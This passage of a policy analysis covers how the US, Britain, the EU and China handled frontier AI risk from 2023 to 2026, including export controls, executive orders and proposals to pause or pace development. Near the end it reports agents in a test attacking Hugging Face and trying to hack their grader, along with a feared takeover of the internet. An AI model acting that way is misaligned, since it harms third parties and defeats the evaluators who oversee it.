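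More than 10,000 people and organisations had responded to a public consultation. Several large companies complained about a "patchwork" of state laws, and OpenAI proposed relief from such laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Anthropic wanted the government to test models for national security risks, tighten chip controls and help protect AI laboratories from spies. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, asked for mandatory off-switches and a moratorium on systems that might escape human control.

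CSET found that the plan included many of the prominent requests, among them faster permits, pressure on state laws, better security for laboratories and data centres, and federal research on interpretability. The plan does not mention immigration, although companies such as Google had stressed it in their requests and Biden's memorandum had treated visas for AI experts as a national security priority. A government that cared only about winning the AI race would presumably want the world's best engineers, so domestic politics could override even that goal.

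The drafters often agreed to requests for more research, testing or security from people worried about catastrophe, but they took up neither the moratorium nor the off-switches. A government intent on dominance would want some of the same measures anyway, such as laboratory security, so their inclusion doesn't by itself show that safety experts shaped the text.

Under the White House's AI Action Plan, agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding, but not to interfere with "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw this as an attempt to achieve some of the effect of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which Congress had just rejected. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, considered it a sensible retreat from that ban and doubted that there was much AI-related funding to withhold.

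Trump resolved the ambiguity in December 2025 with an order published in the Federal Register. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeated the aim of dominance and required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. This put national lead in direct conflict with conditional scaling, because the only binding US version of conditional scaling was in state laws.

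### A lead for safety or only for dominance?

The Action Plan does not specify who could order a slowdown, on what evidence or for how long. A government that wanted a lead for the sake of safety would decide these things. The plan describes slowness only as a fault, for example in hospitals that take too long to adopt AI.

America's AI Action Plan does include a promise to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks", and CAISI's tests could in principle produce the evidence for a slowdown. But the plan doesn't specify what happens after a test. If a test showed CAISI and the developer that a new model could design a pandemic virus, the plan would not change who decides whether to release it.

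The way the Action Plan measures the lead also makes it hard to use the lead for extra testing. Aschenbrenner and Amodei counted it in months or years. The Action Plan measures it largely by the size of the American ecosystem and by how many countries build on it. Rubio, quoted by the White House (2025), wanted to ensure that the world "continues to run on American technology". A country can't save up market share for later use, and if it slows down to test, customers may go elsewhere.

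Open models show most clearly the difference between wanting the world to use American AI and wanting a head start that allows time for caution. The plan aimed to make American open models global standards, and it left the choice to publish weights to developers. People in China can download those weights as easily as people in the US, so the policy makes sense for the first goal but much less for the second. Caleb Withers of CNAS, however, thought the plan arguably left room to restrict open models later if evidence of danger appeared.

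Some people who worried about frontier AI nevertheless welcomed the plan. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, praised its sections on national security testing, interpretability and incident response. Citing Aschenbrenner, he called the security of AI laboratories crucial. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the plan in *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) for building cybersecurity into all three pillars. But Edwards (2025), in *White House unveils sweeping plan to "win" global AI race through deregulation*, reported that critics already saw it as a big favour to Big Tech.

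Both camps could find evidence in the plan. Bullock's examples are real, and several go beyond what a purely deregulatory government would have included. But almost all of them are tasks for federal agencies, and the passages about AI companies mostly free them from duties. Bullock wrote that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. As a strategy, the third step on the scale, the plan adopted the aim of staying ahead and some useful safety research, but not the idea that connects them.

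### Selling chips to the rival

The administration was willing to compromise even on the aim of staying ahead. The AI Action Plan described denying adversaries advanced computing power as a matter of national security. Yet about a week before publishing it, the administration had agreed to let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip designed to fall within the export limits, after stopping those sales in April. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government.

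If the lead is measured in months, these sales shorten it. Amodei's version of national lead depended on keeping such chips from adversaries. Sacks argued instead that without American chips, Chinese developers would turn to Huawei, which would grow into a global competitor. Selling to China, a very large customer, also serves the goal of having the world run on American technology. The sales therefore fit fairly well with market dominance but are hard to reconcile with national lead as its safety-minded advocates described it.

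The government continued to pursue denial, though. Prosecutors have charged people with smuggling Nvidia chips to China, so the export controls are on the fifth step, enforced law. In November 2026 the Commerce Department addressed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule, in effect since 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A Chinese developer might now find it easier to buy an approved American chip for use at home than to rent a better one abroad.

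### Washington withdraws a model

By the spring of 2026, American models had become good enough at hacking that the government wanted to see them before everyone else did. Officials drafted an executive order, but on 21 May Trump refused to sign it a few hours before the ceremony because he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead," according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says he reportedly changed his mind after Sacks, who had by then left his post, raised concerns.

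On 2 June, Trump signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out or help with cyberattacks, and use it to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have crossed it. A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that power grid operators or banks, for example, can use the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get it.

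Two years after ministers at Seoul had planned to work on shared thresholds, the US government was secretly setting its own threshold for a single kind of danger. Crossing that threshold triggers an invitation to cooperate, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described a continuing shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security. It warned that the voluntary design would leave gaps if major developers stayed out or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks.

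The legal force behind this cooperation soon became less clear. On 12 June the government used export control law to bar every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company responded by switching off both models for all customers, as Xinhua reported in *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. ABC News's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) described them as a weeks-long ban tied to cybersecurity concerns.

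Critics objected more to the method than to the concern behind it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary. The decision had apparently followed a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards, and officials had used neither a formal test nor an agreed threshold. They had also stretched an export law to cover a product already in use at home. Given the administration's quarrels with Anthropic, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was responding to a danger or punishing a company it disliked.

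Two weeks after the ban began, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, and that it was doing so under pressure. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described these moves as a shift that could slow American innovation and hand a victory to Chinese competitors. In early August the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, called the framework voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

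That is a fair description of the pressure on developers, but not of the law. Just Security, a forum for legal analysis, argued that Trump could not have imposed mandatory licensing through the June order without invoking an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. But a developer that had seen the government shut down a competitor's best product would hesitate to decline an invitation from the same officials.

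### Was the government spending its lead?

In 2026, an administration that had promised to free developers was delaying their models. This looks at first like a break with the Action Plan, and comparing how each official text treats a slowdown shows how large the break was.

| | Who can order a slowdown? | On what evidence? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's memorandum, 2024 | Nobody; the institute advises the developer | Voluntary tests before release | Not specified |
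| Action Plan, 2025 | Nobody | Evaluations in partnership with developers | Not specified |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Nobody; the developer may grant early access | A classified test of cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days |
| Directive to Anthropic, June 2026 | The Commerce Department | Apparently a report of a jailbreak | Until lifted, 18 days later |

Executive Order 14409 comes closer than any other official US text to using a lead for caution. Holding back a model for a month while banks and hospitals repair their software helps only if no hostile group can get an equally good model in the meantime. The government is relying on American companies being ahead, and using a few weeks of that lead for defence. This is far shorter than Amodei's buffer of a year or two, and it gives people time to prepare for one kind of attack rather than to understand or control the model. Trump's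 hesitation in May suggests that he saw even this delay as a significant sacrifice.

The 30-day delay also protects people only if no foreign model reaches the same hacking ability in that time. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the August framework leaves out open models, including advanced Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. A lobbyist told the outlet that a system built on voluntary cooperation was never going to be the right tool for those models.

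The directive to Anthropic briefly stopped a leading model outright, which no halt clause had done. But it prohibited only use by foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic saw no other way to comply. The directive applied the logic of national lead to a model instead of a chip, since it served the purpose of export controls, which is to keep a powerful technology out of foreign hands. It wasn't conditional scaling, because officials had set no danger level in advance, and other companies carried on.

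On 5 June, a week earlier, Trump had also signed a national security memorandum to speed up military and intelligence use of AI. It directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. This fits the same pattern, in which the government wanted to be among the first to use the strongest models and to have more control over who used them.

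### Racing and talking

Trump showed no sign of giving up the AI race with China. At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, he repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes him as saying "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He added that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would keep its lead.

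China's president, Xi Jinping, made a state visit to Washington the same week. Afterwards the United States announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on some "joint guardrails" without describing any, while China stressed keeping AI under human control in its account. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, mentioned an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America did not find it in any written statement from the talks.

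A government can pursue a national lead and still hold talks with its rival. Aschenbrenner also planned for a deal with China once the United States was clearly winning, and Trump's boast that the country is far ahead would fit that timing. But Aschenbrenner proposed terms, while Trump hasn't named a safety rule he wants from China or anything he would give up to get it.

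## Did governments outside the United States also choose national lead?

At the AI Action Summit in Paris (10–11 February 2025), Vice President JD Vance defended the goal of American global dominance in AI before foreign leaders, less than three weeks after Trump had made it official policy. Many of those leaders had also come to talk about growth and investment. But wanting a bigger AI industry doesn't mean a government expects to lead the world, and even a government that wants to lead may not intend to use its lead for safety.

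### From safety to action in Paris

Ministers at the Seoul summit had hoped to consider proposals for shared danger thresholds at the Paris summit, but France set a different agenda. South Korea had already dropped "safety" from the summit's name, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted, and France put "action" in its place. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for AI, told the Washington AI Network (2024) that talk of safety tended to focus on risks and kept people from being "on the front foot". She wanted to review the existing voluntary commitments and move towards technical standards, without adding new commitments. She gave this interview in July 2024, before Trump's re-election, so his return to office cannot explain France's change of agenda.

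*From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) lists five themes for the Paris summit: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, which included safety, and global governance. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Paris drew more than 1,000 people, compared with about 100 at Bletchley, and France announced investment commitments of over €109 billion. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes discussion of risk as "excised" from the programme. Participants presented the companies' safety frameworks, which were due by the summit, in hotels around the city.

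Vance told the leaders that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but to talk about opportunity, according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) excerpts his promises to keep American AI the "gold standard worldwide" and to resist excessive regulation. *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (lmmx, 2025) also records him promising to keep AI capabilities from adversaries and warning allies against cheap technology from authoritarian states. That promise and warning match the geopolitical half of the national-lead program. He did not suggest that the United States might use its lead to slow down.

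Vance argued against safety rules on the grounds that established companies may ask for them to keep out competitors. That is a reasonable worry about rules that apply to everyone. It is a weaker objection to rules for frontier models alone, since legislators can exempt small developers, as California later did.

About 60 countries and international bodies, including China, endorsed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Most of it concerns access to AI, jobs and energy use. In the one paragraph on trust and safety, the signatories commend the earlier summits, "note" the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep working on transparency and on risks to information integrity. They do not mention shared thresholds or catastrophic harm, so the text is weaker than the Bletchley Declaration, which is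 itself on the lowest step of uptake. The same paragraph appears in the Council of the European Union's copy of the statement (2025), circulated four days earlier, so Vance's speech did not weaken it.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the international AI declaration. The US government gave no reasons, according to the Law Gazette, though CSIS reports that it disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. A British spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied that Britain was following Trump.

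The British explanation is only partly convincing. Britain had written and signed a vague declaration at Bletchley, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it hard to see what the government objected to in the Paris declaration. A British AI trade body welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Still, three days after refusing to sign, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits its stated concern with security.

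CSIS also reports that the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, and that Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. Amodei wanted democracies to lead in AI, yet a summit about investment and competition disappointed him too, so its hosts had probably adopted something other than his program.

### Three aims that sound alike

Governments that talk about an AI race may have any of three aims. They may want to lead the world. They may want only to avoid falling further behind, even if other countries stay well ahead. Or they may want to control their own supply of AI, so that no foreign company or government can cut them off from the computers and models they rely on.

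Trying to lead partly resembles the safety experts' argument, but trying to catch up or to secure one's own supply does not. Aschenbrenner and Amodei wanted the leading country or coalition to be far enough ahead to use some of its lead for caution. A country that is catching up has no lead to use. A country that wants its own supply may be guarding against its allies as much as its enemies, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's coalition of democracies pooling their advantages.

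### Britain wants a stake in the frontier

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published a month before the Paris summit, includes all three aims. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped prepare the Bletchley summit, wrote it. In the foreword, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, warned that Britain risked falling behind the United States and China. Clifford wanted the country to lead in building and using AI. He also recommended "sovereign" computing capacity, which the state could direct to national priorities, or to critical services if markets failed. He expected this to be the smallest part of Britain's computing supply.

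Clifford's plan was independent advice until Prime Minister Keir Starmer endorsed it in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) and promised to make Britain "an AI superpower". His endorsement puts the plan on the third step, official strategy.

Clifford comes closest to the experts' reasoning when he discusses "national champions", British companies at the frontier of AI. He argued that they would bring economic benefits and give Britain influence over the values, safety and governance of future AI. He proposed a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to offer companies investment, computing power and data in exchange for such influence.

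This is a safety argument for national investment, but unlike Aschenbrenner, who wanted a lead to gain time, Clifford wanted a stake to gain influence. A stake is more realistic for a medium-sized country because it doesn't require being first. It also achieves less, since a careful British company would not make a careless American or Chinese one slow down. Clifford also did not propose holding back any adversary, and Kyle's foreword treats the United States and China alike as countries that are ahead.

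On 14 February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". The announcement does not mention loss of human control, a central fear of many safety experts.

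The institute's later work mostly supports Kyle's account. The UK government's progress report *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) put the institute's budget at £240 million and reported that its staff, including more than 100 researchers, had tested 30 frontier models. The institute was also running an international project on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. This funding suggests that the government was still interested in frontier risk.

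The same report, from January 2026, lists 38 of Clifford's 50 actions as complete and up to £500 million in funding for the Sovereign AI Unit. The unit's early projects were modest compared with the talk of a superpower, and included £8 million for a drug-discovery dataset and computing time for a materials model at Cambridge. Both may be good investments, but neither would put a British general-purpose model at the frontier.

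By late 2026, dependence had become the more prominent concern. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, warned that Britain could end up as a "high-value AI customer" and urged ministers to write a sovereignty plan (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). Days later, HM Treasury promised to help home-grown companies expand and to keep the country safe from threats (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* puts the cost of the government's sovereignty plan at £1.1 billion. Liz Kendall, who had been technology secretary in January, wrote on 30 November that AI had not so far been a top priority for the government (*Prepare or decline*, 2026).

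### Europe builds its own computers

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke in Paris straight after Vance. She said that global leadership in AI was "still up for grabs" and complained of hearing too often that Europe was late to the race, as China Daily reported. The day before, Macron had called for a "Notre Dame strategy", named after the cathedral's rapid rebuilding. Hallam (2025), in *Macron says France will apply 'Notre Dame strategy' on AI*, discussed this alongside the risk of Europe falling behind the United States and China.

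Von der Leyen also announced InvestAI, a scheme to raise €200 billion. The Commission was to contribute €50 billion, and companies and investors had pledged the other €150 billion. Part of the scheme was for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the Commission aimed to make Europe a global leader in AI and planned up to five gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

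The plans for the programme have since grown. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reports that in November 2026 von der Leyen spoke of seven gigafactories for about €30 billion. She thought Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty. Later that month the EU's envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, according to EUbusiness's *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026).

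Europe's leaders talk about leading, but their money and targets are for catching up and relying less on others. The 15% target implies that Europe does not expect to lead. Even the aim of relying less on others has limits. Neuillé pointed out that France still needed American chips and investors to build up Mistral, its best-known AI company.

### China wants self-reliance at home and cooperation abroad

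China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan. Addressed to other countries, it proposes common standards, open-source models, and help for developing countries with computing power and training. In Shanghai the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. On safety, the plan recommends risk assessments, testing, different rules for different levels of risk, and sharing information about threats. These measures are parts of conditional scaling, but the plan sets no danger level at which anyone must stop. It belongs on the lowest step because it is a non-binding proposal.

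China's leaders spoke differently to their own officials than to foreign audiences. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI, including advanced chips and basic software under Chinese control, and told officials to face up to the gaps and redouble their efforts. He also described AI's risks as unprecedented and called for early warning and emergency response systems. A 2017 State Council plan had already set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

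China therefore has all three aims, and a more plausible claim to the first than Britain or the EU. American export controls give it an unusually strong reason to want its own chips. But Xi did not argue that China must be ahead so that it could slow down without falling behind. China also promotes open-source AI, arguing that wide access will spread the benefits, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). Giving models away may win China influence, but it also gives up any head start those models provide.

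| | Leading the world | Not falling behind | Controlling supply | Using a lead to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | An "AI superpower" | Warnings about the United States and China | Sovereign computing; national champions | No provision |
| EU | Leadership "up for grabs" | A proposed 15% of world computing capacity by 2030 | Seven planned gigafactories | No provision |
| China | Main centre of AI innovation by 2030 | Orders to face up to the gaps | Its own chips and software | No provision |

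### Can a government regulate the frontier and race towards it?

Britain and the EU were paying to build up their own AI industries while trying to limit frontier risk. Kyle saw no conflict between the two. He argued in a statement to Parliament (*AI Security Institute*, 2025) that none of the growth he wanted was possible unless Britain could mitigate AI's risks.

In principle he was right, since a government can fund a company and still require it to stop at a preset danger level. The EU's choices can be read this way. Macron promised in Paris to simplify Europe's rules, and the EU later delayed some of them. It did not delay the rules for frontier models, which are the ones to keep if the worst dangers come from those models.

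Some European governments resisted rules that threatened a national champion. Neuillé recalls that France, Germany and Italy tried to loosen the AI Act during negotiations, arguing that it could be lethal for Mistral and other promising European companies. France voted for the Act only after pushing through amendments. Mistral later signed the EU's code of practice but missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework.

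Britain has a subtler version of the problem because its government needs AI companies' goodwill for both growth and safety, which will make it harder to threaten them with a law. Its institute tests models that companies choose to share, and Clifford advised that any regulation should preserve the companies' trust. The announcement of the institute's new name also included a partnership between the Sovereign AI unit and Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. Nothing suggests that this softened a test result.

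In October 2026 the government tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems wherever in the world the companies are based, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If Parliament passes the clause and ministers use it, the institute would no longer depend on invitations. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported the same month that ministers had not settled how far regulation should go or which risks it should cover.

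Britain and the EU have so far had little difficulty pursuing both programs, because most frontier AI companies are American and it is easy to regulate foreign companies strictly while subsidising domestic ones. The policy will be coherent if a European regulator is prepared to withdraw a dangerous model made by Mistral, or if a British regulator is prepared to withdraw one made by a company that the Sovereign AI Unit has funded.

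## Did any government adopt a pause?

No national government seems to have adopted a pause, or even to have issued an official statement endorsing a general halt, the lowest level of uptake. The closest thing is a bill that two American legislators proposed in September 2026. A pause is the only program that rejects the assumption that development continues, which regulation and racing share and which allowed Britain and the EU to combine them.

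### How officials answered the 2023 letter

The March 2023 letter called for a moratorium, but officials in Washington talked about responsibility instead. On 4 April, President Biden told his science advisers that companies must make sure their products were safe before releasing them. Asked by a reporter whether AI was dangerous, he said it remained to be seen. A month later, Vice President Kamala Harris called in the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and by July the administration had brokered the voluntary commitments.

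Other American officials rejected the pause. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, argued in May 2023 that potential adversaries would keep developing AI if the United States stopped. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired a hearing on AI that month, wanted safeguards but thought that stopping would mean ignoring the problem while rivals moved ahead.

The British government published a white paper on AI a week after the date on the letter. Officials had been preparing it for months, so it wasn't a reply, but it took the opposite approach. Ministers planned to rely on existing regulators and avoid new legislation at first. In October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate something it did not yet fully understand.

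The warmest response came from members of the European Parliament. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reports that in April Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who were steering the AI Act through Parliament, appealed to Ursula von der Leyen, Biden and other governments to agree quickly on provisional principles for developing, controlling and using very powerful AI. Negotiators from the other political groups also signed the appeal. The signatories shared the letter's central worry but not its more alarmist passages, and they asked for a summit rather than a moratorium. They spoke for a group of legislators, not for the Commission or any member state.

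Officials who took the letter seriously treated it as a reason to regulate sooner. Its signatories had also asked for regulation, but they wanted governments to work on it during a pause in training.

### Blocks that were not pauses

People most often cite Italy as an exception. On 30 March 2023, eight days after the date on the letter, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. The authority had found no legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model and no check on users' ages, and it was concerned about a recent leak of user data. OpenAI restored service on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to their data being used for training.

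Italy's order did not halt AI development in general. OpenAI could keep training its next model, its competitors were unaffected, and the authority would have had the same complaints about a much weaker chatbot that handled data the same way.

The American directive of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off two models for 18 days, comes closer to a pause because it arose from a security concern about frontier models. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic did not believe the concern warranted the government's steps. But the directive only restricted who could use two finished models and did not prohibit Anthropic or anyone else from training better ones.

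OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026, and Anthropic held back general releases from 30 November. These decisions don't count as government pauses either, because no government ordered them and each company could reverse its own at any time.

### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

After 2023, campaigners looked for demands that governments might find easier to accept. In September 2025, as the UN General Assembly opened, more than 200 prominent people signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They warned that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities" and that it would become increasingly difficult to keep meaningful human control. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits AI must never cross and a way to enforce them.

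Whether a red line amounts to a pause depends on where governments draw it. A ban on building AI that can copy itself without permission could stop some research at once, while a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would not interrupt any training runs. The signatories left that choice to governments, which made the call easier to sign but also let a government support it without accepting any halt. The United States did not support the call. Two days after the call's launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

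The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement was a clearer request for a pause, since it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signatories included former senior officials such as Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but no government appears to have endorsed it.

By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a campaign by ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence. The statement they supported called for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. This demand was more cautious than ControlAI's own and did not commit them to a pause.

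### What the public told pollsters

The public was not asking for faster AI development. YouGov and the research group Rethink Priorities both polled Americans about a pause within weeks of the letter. Three advocacy groups, the AI Policy Institute, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, later commissioned their own polls.

| Poll | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, April 2023 | After a description of the open letter: do you support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development? | 69% support |
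| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | Do you support a pause on certain AI research? | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, US, July 2023 | Should AI development slow down or speed up? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| ControlAI (by YouGov), Britain, January 2025 | Should the law ban the development of AI smarter than people? | 60% in favour of a ban |
| Future of Life Institute, US, October 2025 | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

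Two polls taken in the same month differ by 18 points, which is a good reason not to rely on any single figure. YouGov first told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders supported a pause, which probably raised support in its poll. The October 2025 result also combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe with people who never want it. Still, public opinion leans the same way in every poll, including the two that no campaign group paid for.

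It is less clear how much people cared. Someone can favour a pause when a pollster asks and still base their vote on rents or hospitals. People might also answer differently if the question mentioned a drawback, such as letting China catch up.

By September 2026, American politicians evidently thought voters cared about AI. Fortune reported in *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) that potential presidential candidates were rushing out AI proposals. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. Both responded to public worry with more regulation, as officials had in 2023.

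### "Pacing" is not pausing

The claim that no government adopted a pause faces its hardest test in autumn 2026, when even the heads of the leading companies wanted to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors. Amodei thought this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, during a test, attacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

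His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and can report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
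3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. This is conditional scaling with better outside verification, plus a limit on speed that METR's 2023 plan did not include.

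He had seen little sense in the 2023 proposal because, he argued, the models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying them for clues to later dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models misbehaved in ways that researchers could learn from, so he now wanted time, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

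This is a fair point about using a pause for research on the models themselves, but it is weaker against the other uses. The 2023 signatories also wanted shared safety protocols, regulators and auditors, none of which required a model capable of deception. In September 2026, governments were still discussing common standards.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's idea but did not help work out the details (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, then called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address to world leaders on 22 September (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

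Guterres does not lead a government and can't make one slow down. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only a few AI companies and their home governments could apply "the brakes". Tony Oweke, who had helped Kenya's mission secure the creation of the UN's two new AI bodies, expected the latest developments to change little at the UN in the short run. Member states can review those bodies, and perhaps give them more power, only in 2027 or 2028. But they can propose a General Assembly resolution at any time, so slow procedure does not fully explain why no government proposed a pause.

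The day after Guterres spoke, Amodei and Altman asked the Security Council for international safeguards. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports how governments replied. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that the executives were right and promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain led the G20 the following year. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and promoted open-source models. Kratsios answered most directly, saying that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI development or to constrain it with new global governance.

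The White House accepted some self-policing by AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei later noted that the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration had adopted part of Amodei's first step, the step that slows development the least.

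### What leaders signed in September

On 21 September, Norway and Finland led a group of leaders in issuing a joint appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reproduces the appeal with the official list of 22 signatories. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, so the list covers 20 countries. Aguirre counted 22 countries, apparently by counting names.

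Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were among the 20. The United States and China, where companies build most frontier models, were not, and neither was Britain. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed out France's absence.

The leaders noted warnings that development might outpace society's ability to manage the risks, and they insisted that AI remain under human control. They asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure all regions have access to expertise. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

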